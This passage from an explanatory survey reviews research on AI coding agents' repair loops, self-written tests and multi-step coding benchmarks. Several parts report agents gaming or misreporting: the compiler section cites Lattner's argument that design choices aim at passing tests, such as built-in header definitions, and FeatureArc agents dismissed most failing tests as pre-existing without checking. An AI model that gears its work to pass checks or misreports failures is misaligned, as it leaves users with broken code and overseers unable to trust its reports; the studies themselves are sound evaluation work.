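Researchers had built such loops around language models by 2022, and several studies in 2023 tested how much they help. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, then explain it line by line and revise it for up to ten rounds. The models learned the procedure from a few worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In one task, they translated 560 C++ functions into Python with access to all ten tests for each function. In another, they solved the MBPP problems with access to one of the three tests for each. The table gives the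 percentage of final programs that were correct.

| Feedback before revision | Translation, Codex | Translation, GPT-3.5 | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-3.5 | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 |
| The model's own verdict, no tests run | 83.4 | 89.1 | 78.2 | 57.6 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| A bare verdict, using the tests | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
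| Full test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| Full test results and the model's explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 |

Running the tests helped every model on both tasks, but the benefit of adding failure details varied. On code translation, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 3.6 points when it was told only whether its code passed, and by 11.5 points when it was given the full test results. On MBPP, the gains were 6.0 and 7.8 points.

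Chen and colleagues classified successful repairs and found that 62% to 69% fixed a wrong output, while the rest fixed a runtime error. In more than a tenth of the MBPP cases, the model only had to reorder the function's arguments or match their types, which the instructions had not specified but the test revealed.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory: after a failed attempt, the model writes a short note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. For programming tasks, the model also wrote up to six tests of its own. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall to false passes, since 16.3% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

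They also tested the loop with parts removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. The model solved 60% in a single attempt. With notes but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when a program was finished and went on to damage correct ones. With tests but no notes, it stayed at 60%, since the tests revealed errors that it then failed to fix. With both, it solved 68%. These results fit the view that detecting an error is separate from diagnosing it, but each eight-point difference represents only four programs.

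A test suite can guide the repair of a failed program or pick out a correct program from many fresh attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues compared these uses in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), allowing each the same total number of generated programs. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles. When it wrote ten programs for each problem and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Repairs tended to succeed on the easier problems, where another fresh attempt also had a good chance.

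The tests that triggered a repair in this experiment also decided the score, so undetected failures could not have limited repair. Olausson and colleagues suspected that poor diagnosis did. They asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 failing programs written by GPT-4, collected two explanations for each program, and had GPT-4 attempt 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of repairs that passed was 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations and 52.6% with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%.

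Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 bug explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. Only the programmers ever said they were unsure. Nearly half of the repairs still failed with human help, so an accurate explanation of a bug doesn't guarantee a fix.

These experiments used self-contained puzzles. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) used real bug reports from Python projects and tested the effect of catching errors before they reached the file. They gave GPT-4 Turbo an editing command with a built-in linter. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the tool discarded the edit, displayed the error with the code before and after the edit, and prompted the model to try again.

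On 300 tasks, the agent solved 18.0% with this command, 15.0% (nine fewer tasks) with the same command but no linter, and 10.3% when it had to edit files through ordinary shell commands. The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one rejection the chance fell to 57.2%. Part of that drop must be due to selection, because difficult edits are more likely to fail on both the first and second attempts.

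Yang and colleagues then had a model classify the failed runs. It attributed 23.4% to a series of failed edits and 52.0% to solutions that were incorrect or too narrow. A linter can't catch failures of the second kind, because the code is valid but does the wrong thing.

Repair loops that use external signals have since become the norm. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system they surveyed bases its critique on signals from sources such as execution, retrieval or a solver.

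### How repeated repair breaks working code

A coding agent can break a program it has already fixed. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured how often this happens by making Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise programs from 30 HumanEval repair tasks three times, whether or not they were already correct. When the model had up-to-date test results, 82.0% of runs had a correct program after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. Counting a run as solved if any revision was correct would hide these losses, because the share of such runs rose from 82.0% to 85.3% over the three revisions.

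There were 150 runs of this kind, so the percentages can be turned into counts. Between the first and second revisions, the model fixed 4 of 27 wrong programs and broke 26 of 123 correct ones. The earlier formula for the change in accuracy, (1 − a)f − ab, becomes negative when

a > f / (f + b).

Here *f* is 4/27 (15%) and *b* is 26/123 (21%), so the threshold is 41%. Because 82% of the programs were already correct, another forced revision would, on average, break more programs than it fixed.

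Requiring a program to pass tests before a coding agent stops can reduce how often the agent accepts wrong programs. Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded runs under different stopping rules. When the model could stop just by declaring that it was done, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. When the program also had to pass the tests the model could see, that share fell to 2.4%, and the share of runs that ended with an accepted, correct program rose from 70.3% to 77.8%.

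Stopping once a check passes works only if the result describes the current code. Agents can easily lose track of whether it does, for example when an old error message stays in the transcript after the agent has fixed the error, or when a second agent changes a file while the first is still reading its test log. To measure the effect of outdated reports, Gao and colleagues chose 27 tasks and saved one wrong and one correct program for each. They then gave the model different reports about the same saved program and allowed it to leave the code unchanged. The "old failure report" described the wrong program but accompanied the correct one. The "neutral text" was as long as a report but contained nothing about the task. Every count is out of 135.

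| Report given to the model | Wrong programs fixed, 7B model | Correct programs broken, 7B model | Wrong programs fixed, 14B model | Correct programs broken, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail | 105 | 0 | 115 | 4 |
| Current test results | 113 | 5 | 120 | 4 |
| No report | 97 | 0 | 126 | 10 |
| Neutral text | 105 | 2 | 119 | 17 |
| Old failure report | – | 12 | – | 34 |

The larger model broke 25% of correct programs when it read an outdated test report and 3% when it read a current one. Only this difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger model also broke 17 programs when it read neutral text, so some of the damage seems to come from any long message that appears to call for an edit. Current test results helped with repair less than one might expect, as the larger model fixed slightly more wrong programs with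 no report.

One task was a letter-shifting cipher with nearly the same bug as `encrypt`. The wrong version moved letters by 12 places and the correct version by 4. When the 7B model received the old report alongside the correct program, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report's inputs and expected outputs were accurate, but the failure was wrongly presented as one that the current code had produced.

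Gao and colleagues therefore propose that the harness attach two fingerprints to every test result, one computed from the code and one from the test suite. Before the agent acts on a result, the harness fingerprints the current code. If this doesn't match the code fingerprint attached to the result, the harness reruns the tests instead of allowing an edit. In a replay of the recorded runs, this rule caught all 12 and all 34 of the cases caused by outdated reports.

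A harness can also lose correct code by mistaking a model's reply for a new program. The 7B model had five correct programs replaced by faulty ones after it read current results, all on one task. It had replied only that it was done, and the harness treated this reply as a faulty new program. A separate action for leaving the code unchanged would have prevented all five losses.

Stricter protection can reduce the number of successful repairs. In another experiment with the 7B model, the harness accepted a change only if it passed an additional set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. The number of correct programs that ended up broken fell from 13 of 135 to none, but the number of wrong programs repaired also fell, from 100 to 93. The function-level experiments used small models and short functions, and most of the harm occurred in a few tasks. Gao and colleagues also tried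 a fuller set of protections on 24 bugs in real projects, but the agents finished too few of those tasks to support firm conclusions. How often a current frontier model would break correct code is still unknown, but results need to be matched to the code they came from whatever the model's size.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a far larger repair loop, in which 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a C compiler from scratch in Rust. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long and could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

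No agent was in charge. Each worked in its own container, with its own copy of the code and no internet access. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced one of them to choose a different task. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' changes, and the harness started a new session with no memory of the last one.

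Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the surrounding feedback. He collected established compiler test suites, including the "torture" tests from GCC, a widely used C compiler, and wrote scripts that tried to build open-source projects. When he noticed the agents making a new kind of mistake, he designed tests for it. He thinks the verifier has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

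He also designed the test output for a language model. The test program printed a few lines at most and sent the details to a log, which put each error on the same line as its cause so that a text search would find both. Because Claude can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, the program had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so it could recognise regressions, but varied across agents so that together they covered the whole suite.

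Near the end of the project, new features began to break old ones frequently. Carlini responded by adding *continuous integration*, a system that runs the tests on every submitted change, and kept changes out of the shared code if they broke something that worked. This automated the regression check from the `encrypt` example.

The agents could easily work in parallel on individual tests, because each could take a different failing one. But building the Linux kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. A kernel failure is also a very imprecise signal, since any of the kernel's many source files could be the cause.

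Carlini used GCC as a trusted program. A new test script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down the source of the fault. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Different agents could now work on different files. The method can miss pairs of files that each work alone but fail together, so for these Carlini used delta debugging, a systematic search for the smallest combination that still fails.

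Comparison with a trusted program usually shows which input exposes a fault, but not where the fault is. In this case it could also locate the fault, because the kernel consists of separate files and the two compilers' output could be mixed. An agent cannot use this method if the parts are not interchangeable or if it has no trusted program, such as GCC, to compare with.

The finished compiler passed 99% of most test suites, but Carlini lists substantial failures:

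- It could not produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors within the size limit. Its version exceeded 60 kilobytes where Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for this step.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's.
- It failed to build some projects.
- Its output ran less efficiently with every optimisation on than GCC's output with every optimisation off.

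Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and did not fully succeed, and new features and bug fixes still frequently broke existing behaviour.

Tests from outside the project found further faults. Regehr (2026), in *Claude C Compiler*, cites a trial in which the compiler produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs randomly generated by Csmith and 5 of 101 by YARPGen. Such programs combine language features in ways that people rarely do, so the 14% failure rate with Csmith may not apply to ordinary programs, but it is still much higher than a 99% pass rate would suggest.

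The compiler also accepts many programs that it should reject. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that it allows arithmetic on whole data structures and conflicting declarations of the same name, and concludes that it does no type checking. The post attributes this to training data, which consists mostly of code that compiles. The choice of tests probably also contributed, because building working projects doesn't test how the compiler handles invalid code. An agent that used this compiler for its own C programs would not receive most of the type errors that make up the second signal in the table.

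Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system and the Swift language, gave the most detailed criticism. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he calls the project real progress and compares the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project (Lattner, 2026). But he argues that several design choices aim at passing tests rather than at general solutions. For example, the optimiser rereads the text of the assembly code instead of working on a structured representation of the program.

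Lattner's most serious example concerns system headers, the files that describe the functions an operating system offers to C programs. They are much harder to process than ordinary code, and the compiler appears to skip them and use built-in versions of the definitions its tests needed. Lattner therefore expects the compiler to work poorly on code outside its test suite, and thinks its list of reported bugs supports this. The compiler does build several open-source projects, but this is weak evidence against him because building them was part of the agents' work. A program that needs a definition outside the built-in set would show whether the compiler relies on this shortcut.

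In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) finds more generally that coding agents can do good work on tightly constrained tasks but cannot be trusted wherever they have the option of doing something poorly. He proposes constraining them with more executable checks. For the compiler, these could include invalid programs it must reject and unfamiliar headers it must read.

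## Tests that agents write for themselves

Bug reports and feature requests often come without tests for the requested behaviour, so coding agents write their own. These tests do run the program, but the agent bases the expected result on the same reading of the task that it used to write the code.

The `encrypt` function should replace each letter with the one four places later in the alphabet, but the agent's version also shifts spaces, so "hi you" becomes "lmrcsy". If the agent misread "each letter" as "each character", it would make the same mistake when writing a test that contains a space. It would expect "lmrcsy", and the test would pass. If it had understood the task but forgotten about spaces while coding, it would expect "lm csy", and the test would expose the fault.

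Self-written tests can therefore catch mistakes in carrying out a plan, but they tend to confirm a plan that is itself wrong. They can also catch regressions, as well as crashes, which a test can detect without an expected result. Even the test that expects "lmrcsy" would fail if a later edit changed how the function treats spaces, though the failure would be a false alarm if that edit corrected the fault.

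### Writing tests and solving tasks

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Tests hidden from the agents determined whether each issue was solved. Six models from late 2025 used a simple harness that advised them to test edge cases but did not specify how. Four of the models then repeated all 500 tasks with an instruction either to write a new test file or to write none.

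| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Solved | Added instruction | Solved with it | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | Write tests | 73.2% | −3.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Write tests | 71.8% | +9.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | Write none | 60.8% | −49.0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | – | – | – |
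| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | Write none | 58.2% | −32.9% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved more tasks than Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly always did. This is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the two models differ in many other ways. The runs with added instructions are more informative because they compare each model with itself. The totals changed by 0 to 13 tasks out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks both with and without the added instructions, but it gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others.

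These results don't show that testing is useless. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out the code with a short command, and Chen and colleagues counted neither. Agents also didn't always follow the instructions. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files in about 30% of tasks when told to write none. The study found no significant difference in tasks solved, but with one run per condition it could easily have missed a modest benefit from writing tests. Both models told to write no tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

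The contents of the test files suggest another reason they made so little difference. Across five models, the files contained 44,196 statements that printed a value from the running program and only 8,796 assertions. The agent still has to judge whether a printed value is right, and it can get the same value without creating a test file.

### How good the tests are

A test can cover a function and still pass when the function is broken. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, describes a case in which GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes incoming mail. The graders replaced the function with a line that returned 0. The tests still passed, because GPT-5.4 had chosen a scenario in which the program had already seen every message and the correct answer was also 0. A test with unread messages would have failed.

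In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mid-sized open model. Its typical test contained no assertions, so only a crash could make the test fail. The model's tests accepted 68% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Because far more patches were wrong than correct, only 23.5% of those accepted were correct. Training that rewarded the model for tests that rejected wrong patches raised the typical number of assertions to 11 and cut the share of wrong patches accepted to 12.6%.

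Tests can also demand the wrong thing. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library that left out the brackets around certain denominators and so changed the meaning of the formula. The correct fix repairs the rule that decides when to add brackets. A tempting wrong fix simplifies the formula so that the case never arises. The study compares three tests, all of which fail on the original code:

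- A *rigorous* test requires the exact correct output, so it accepts the correct fix and rejects the wrong one.
- A *lax* test requires only that the output differ from the faulty one, so it accepts both.
- A *misaligned* test requires the simplified formula, so it accepts the wrong fix and rejects the correct one.

The researchers had GPT-5-mini fix bugs using tests that four other systems had written from bug reports. Rigorous tests raised its success rate from 67.3% to 75.8%. Lax tests left it at 69.5%, and misaligned tests lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%. A test that reproduces the reported bug is therefore not necessarily useful for repair.

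When the same agent wrote both the fix and the test, the fix was wrong in 38.3% of cases and the test in 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10.6% of cases, but both were wrong in 19.9%. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* attributes the excess to a shared misreading of the issue, but a mix of easy and hard issues would also produce it, because a hard issue makes both errors more likely.

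Tests that an agent writes for itself can miss faults even when the agent has understood the task. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a strong agent with precise specifications wrote correct code but left parts of it untested. For example, the code correctly linked each user's place in a list of results to that user, but no test checked this. When the researchers changed the code to link the place to the login session instead, all the agent's tests passed, while an independent verifier detected the fault.

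Revising code to satisfy a faulty test can produce code that passes the test but is still wrong. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) took 220 patches that failed model-written tests and had a model revise them. Only 22 then passed those tests, and 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. Faulty tests can also lead an agent to try to repair code that already works. On two sets of short programming problems, *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) found that self-written tests failed correct programs more often than they failed wrong ones.

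Agents seem to try more unusual inputs than people do. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that 27.7% of agents' test files used zero as an input, compared with 11.2% of human-written ones. But these results come from reading the files, so they don't show whether the inputs revealed any bugs. The paper's comparison of assertions is unreliable because the analysis could not recognise a common style of Python assertion.

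### Building on unchecked work

SWE-bench tasks end after one fix. In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues studied agents that have to build on their own work. They reconstructed 73 software features from the histories of 53 projects and divided them into 263 stages. In one feature, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds one that starts a job and waits for it to finish, and the third allows files as input.

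Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, received specifications one at a time. Each specification described the required behaviour and gave the exact names and error messages to use. Each agent worked on a feature in one continuous session and could run any checks it liked. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never learned the results and always continued from their own code, even if it was wrong.

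On average, the agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of cases, but the whole feature worked at the end in 28.5%. For the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, these rates were 83.6% and 49.3%. Features with two stages worked in 44.4% of runs, and those with five or more worked in 1.5%.

The later requests do not seem to have been inherently harder. When agents had passed every earlier stage, they passed the next one about 70% of the time, and this rate did not fall at later stages. Agents got the new behaviour right in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, but in 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. The gap remained when Wang and colleagues compared different agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% and 29.0%), so hard features cannot explain it, though weaker agents might account for part of it.

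Wang and colleagues traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to defects from earlier stages. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature. Regressions were much less common. Of the runs that ended with a working feature, 3.3% had broken something that worked before the agent started.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with a passing test of their own, but the new behaviour was barely more likely to be correct in those stages than in the others.

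| Stages | Correct overall | Correct when the last self-test passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a passed stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

These figures imply that agents ended about 77% of correct stages and about 70% of incorrect stages with a passing self-test. Because the two rates are so close, a passing self-test does little to help detect errors.

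One of the researchers checked whether the agents could have known what the hidden tests required, by examining 60 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every requirement and passed but the hidden tests failed. In every stage, the first expectation that the code failed to meet had a basis in the material the agent had. It was explicit in a specification in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

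Some stages failed because the agent used a wrong name. In 18.1% of the failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile against the agent's code, most often because a function or type was missing or had the wrong form. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. An agent's own test would not reveal a wrong name if the test used the same name as the code.

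What agents chose to test predicted correctness better than the test results did. On the same stages, agents whose tests covered every requirement were correct 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for those whose tests covered only some. The difference may partly arise because agents that test every requirement also work more carefully in general.

Agents dismissed most of the failures that their tests reported. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, they called the failure unrelated or pre-existing, but they checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the dismissals were probably justified, since 45.2% of the 367 stages were correct, but an agent can't tell which ones without running that check.

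Agents noticed an earlier failure in only about 5% of the stages that followed one, but they repaired most of the failures they noticed. These findings rely on language models' labels of the recorded runs, and a human reviewer agreed with the labels on 56 of 60 sampled stages. Testing effort also hardly changed after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on tests after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one, as would be expected if it didn't know it had failed.

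### Practices that could make the tests more useful

Running the same test before and after a change costs little and helps to interpret both passes and failures.

| On the starting code | After the change | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The change affected the behaviour that the test measures |
| Passes | Passes | The test is no evidence that the change does what the task asked, though it may guard against regressions |
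| Fails | Fails | The latest change did not introduce the failure |
| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or the task required the old behaviour to change |

In staged work like *FeatureArc*, a defect from the agent's first stage is already in the code when the second stage begins. The test therefore fails both before and after the second-stage edits, which makes the failure look pre-existing. To learn whether it caused the failure, the agent has to run the test on the code from before its first edit.

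Wang and colleagues did not test whether this check would help, but Mohsin and colleagues tested a related one. Their system ran the agent's test with and without the patch, and gave the patch no credit if the test passed both times. It also used the results to decide where to search next. It solved 52.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took about half as many steps. Without comparing the two test runs, it solved 47.4%. An agent asked to audit its own patch up to three times solved 36.8%, slightly below the 37.8% for a single attempt.

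Agents can also derive a test's expected results from the specification. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, tested this on small Python functions that Claude models had written from short requests. A second model wrote the tests, either from the request and advice to cover edge cases or with the full specification as well. Using the specification raised the share of functions that ended up correct by 38 percentage points and cut false alarms from 33% to zero. Doubling the number of tests without the specification barely helped.

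However, the model that wrote the functions had never seen the full specification, so the tests gave it new information. An agent that already has the specification, as the agents in *FeatureArc* did, has less to gain. Haeri and Ghelichi themselves found no benefit on algorithmic problems whose requests were already complete.

Writing tests before the code forces the agent to state what it expects, but those expectations can be wrong. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 fill in missing functions in real projects. The model succeeded 73.6% of the time without tests and 79.6% when it wrote tests first and could not change them. It did slightly better (81.5%) when it reread and revised its code without tests. When it could revise both the code and the tests, it reached 90.8%, and most of the remaining failures still passed its own tests.

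An agent can also check a test by running it on deliberately broken code. The system in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* writes a test before the fix, creates faulty variants of the fix, and strengthens the test if any of them pass. It solved 69.4% of its tasks, about 8 percentage points more than the same agent without these steps. This method would expose a test like GPT-5.4's mail test, which passed on a function that did nothing. It is less likely to expose a misread requirement, because the variants come from the agent's own fix.

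The *FeatureArc* results also suggest that agents should test the requirements of earlier stages, which they rarely did. Rerunning their old tests would catch regressions, but those were uncommon. It would expose few defects carried over from earlier stages, because most incorrect stages had ended with a passing self-written test that would probably pass again. To find those defects, agents would need to write new tests based on the earlier specifications. Wang and colleagues did not try prompting them to do this.

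## How much one outside message repairs in a chain of coding requests

The *FeatureArc* agents rarely found their earlier mistakes, but nobody told them there were any. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of telling agents when they had failed. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains, in each of which an agent carries out 20 requests in a row on the same software project. They ran ten models on these chains, first without feedback and then with a short message whenever a request had failed.

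### The chains and how they are scored

The requests come from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta divided each history into consecutive changes and had language models write a specification for each one. The median change touches three files and about 70 lines. After the first request in a chain, about 73% of requests use a function, class or module that an earlier request introduced.

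Each request starts a new conversation. The agent receives the new specification and the project as it stood after the last request, but none of its earlier reasoning. When it submits, hidden tests taken from the developers' history check the work, but the agent isn't told the result. If the agent makes a mistake on request 3, request 4 starts from the faulty code, though the agent can fix the mistake at any later point.

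The results use four measures:

- A request has a *miss* if its own hidden tests fail after the agent submits it as done.
- A request is complete if its own tests and those of all earlier requests pass. One unrepaired miss therefore makes every later request incomplete too.
- A chain is complete if all the hidden tests pass after request 20, even if something failed along the way.
- A chain is clean if it is complete and had no miss or regression at any point.

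The models complete about 95% of requests when they start from verified code. Within chains, they complete between 66% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 84% (Claude Opus 5.5) of them. On average, they complete 51% of chains, and 39% of chains are clean.

Most incomplete requests had no new failure. Of the 55,545 graded requests, 8.6% had a new failure, and another 18.3% were incomplete only because the agent had not repaired an earlier one.

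In chains with no failure so far, the next request fails about 4.5% of the time on average. At that rate, the compounding formula predicts that 0.955²⁰, or 40%, of chains stay clean, close to the actual 39%. When Cuadron and Gupta fitted a constant rate to each model separately, it overestimated the share of clean chains by 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. For every model, the risk was at least as high over the last five requests as over the first five, so these chains show no sign of the falling risk that Ord described. More chains are complete than clean because some failures were repaired later. Of the 1,697 runs with a failure, 360 passed every test at the end.

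Regressions account for 44% of first failures, and most of them break something the agent built earlier in the chain. In one chain, request 8 asked GPT-5.6 to add three decorators (labels placed above a Python function) to a library for command-line programs. Two of them had to register the function as a command when used alone. Request 9 asked for decorators that could be combined. In its new conversation, the agent saw in the project's history that the latest commit had added the decorators, and decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. After its changes, the decorators worked in combination, but those two did nothing when used alone. The visible tests passed because the tests for request 8 were hidden, and the fault stayed until the end of the chain.

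Some failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. The models that wrote and audited the specifications saw the hidden tests, and no person has yet reviewed the specifications. When another model reran the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures, or one in six, to a test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. Still, other attempts or other models had passed nearly all of the requests in doubt. The projects are also small, with a median of about 420 lines of code at the start of the first chain. Fixed tests can't measure whether code is readable or does what a user wanted.

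### Who wrote the code, and whether it was correct

Very little of the drop in agents' success in chains comes from building on their own code instead of code written by people. Cuadron and Gupta had eleven models attempt the same next request, starting either from the model's own code or from the developers'. Both versions had passed every hidden test up to then. Success was about one point lower on average when models started from their own code, and the differences ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 higher.

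Correctness matters much more. In a separate set of runs, five models worked through each chain in one conversation. The table gives the percentage of next requests that failed their own tests, so it doesn't count the earlier miss again.

| Model | After a verified request | After an undetected miss | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
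| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6 | 25.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9 | 30.4 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9 | 29.3 | – |

The first two columns by themselves exaggerate the harm, because a miss is more likely in a difficult part of a project, where the next request is probably difficult too. The last column controls for this by repeating the same requests starting from the developers' own code. It suggests that harder requests explain about half of the increase for Claude Fable 5 and over a third for GPT-6 Astra. For Kimi K3, the faulty code accounts for all of it. The remaining 8.7-point difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. The control is also imperfect, because these attempts began in fresh conversations and two of the models ran with a different reasoning setting.

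The odds of failing the next request rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 with each additional unrepaired failure, though chains with many failures were probably harder to begin with.

### Ten models as reviewers

A second agent could review the implementation of each request before the next request starts. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models and paired each wrong one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations. The models could write and run tests, and did in 94% to 98% of reviews.

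Seven of the models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it told the two members of a pair apart only 19% of the time. Each strict model accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of those by other models.

Like other self-written tests, the reviewers' tests depended on their writers' reading of the specification. They rejected the wrong implementation and accepted the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. The task was hard because every wrong implementation had already satisfied its author. If hidden tests were faulty as often in this sample as in the benchmark overall, some of the "wrong" implementations also met their specification, and no reviewer could have known to reject them.

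### Repair after a bare rejection

Someone who runs a program can often see that it doesn't work without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta imitated such a person by telling the agent that verification had failed and asking it to fix the project to satisfy the previous specification. The message came from the hidden tests and gave no further detail. Depending on the run, the agent received it either in the conversation where it had made the mistake or in a fresh one along with the old specification.

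| Conversation | Feedback | Models | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Bare rejection, one round | Five models | 29–45% of misses |
| Continuing | Bare rejection, up to eight rounds | GPT-5.6; Kimi K3 | 53.9%; 58.7% of misses |
| Continuing | Names of the failing tests, one round | GPT-5.6; Kimi K3 | 46.4%; 46.8% of misses |
| Fresh, isolated rounds | Bare rejection, one round | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6.1 | 16.8%; 12.6% of failing states |
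| Fresh, isolated rounds | Bare rejection, up to four rounds | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6.1 | 28.8%; 14.4% of failing states |
| Fresh, isolated rounds | Names of the failing tests, one round | Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-6.1 | 44.5%; 37.1% of failing states |
| Fresh, whole chains | None | Ten models | 8–30% of newly failing tests |
| Fresh, whole chains | Bare rejection after each failed request | Ten models | 28–60% of newly failing tests |

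These rates can be compared only within a protocol. The whole-chain rows count individual tests that have just failed for the first time. The isolated rounds start from every request after which something was still failing, so a fault that persists is counted again at each later request, which lowers the rate.

The message itself produced the repairs in the continuing conversations. As a control, Cuadron and Gupta gave three models the same faulty code in a fresh conversation with no message. The next request failed about as often as before for two of the models and 4 points more often for Claude Fable 5.

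A successful repair also seems to make the next request less likely to fail. After a repaired miss, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time, depending on the model, about as often as after verified work. After an unrepaired miss, it failed 23% to 31% of the time. Some of that gap is a selection effect, because the misses agents repair are likely to be in easier parts of a project.

Repeating the rejection helped less each time. GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its misses in the first round, 12% of the remaining ones in the second, and 2% of those still left in the eighth. In the two-state model of recovery, the chance of repair is constant at every step, which is too optimistic here. The misses that GPT-5.6 never repaired took a median of 78 model calls.

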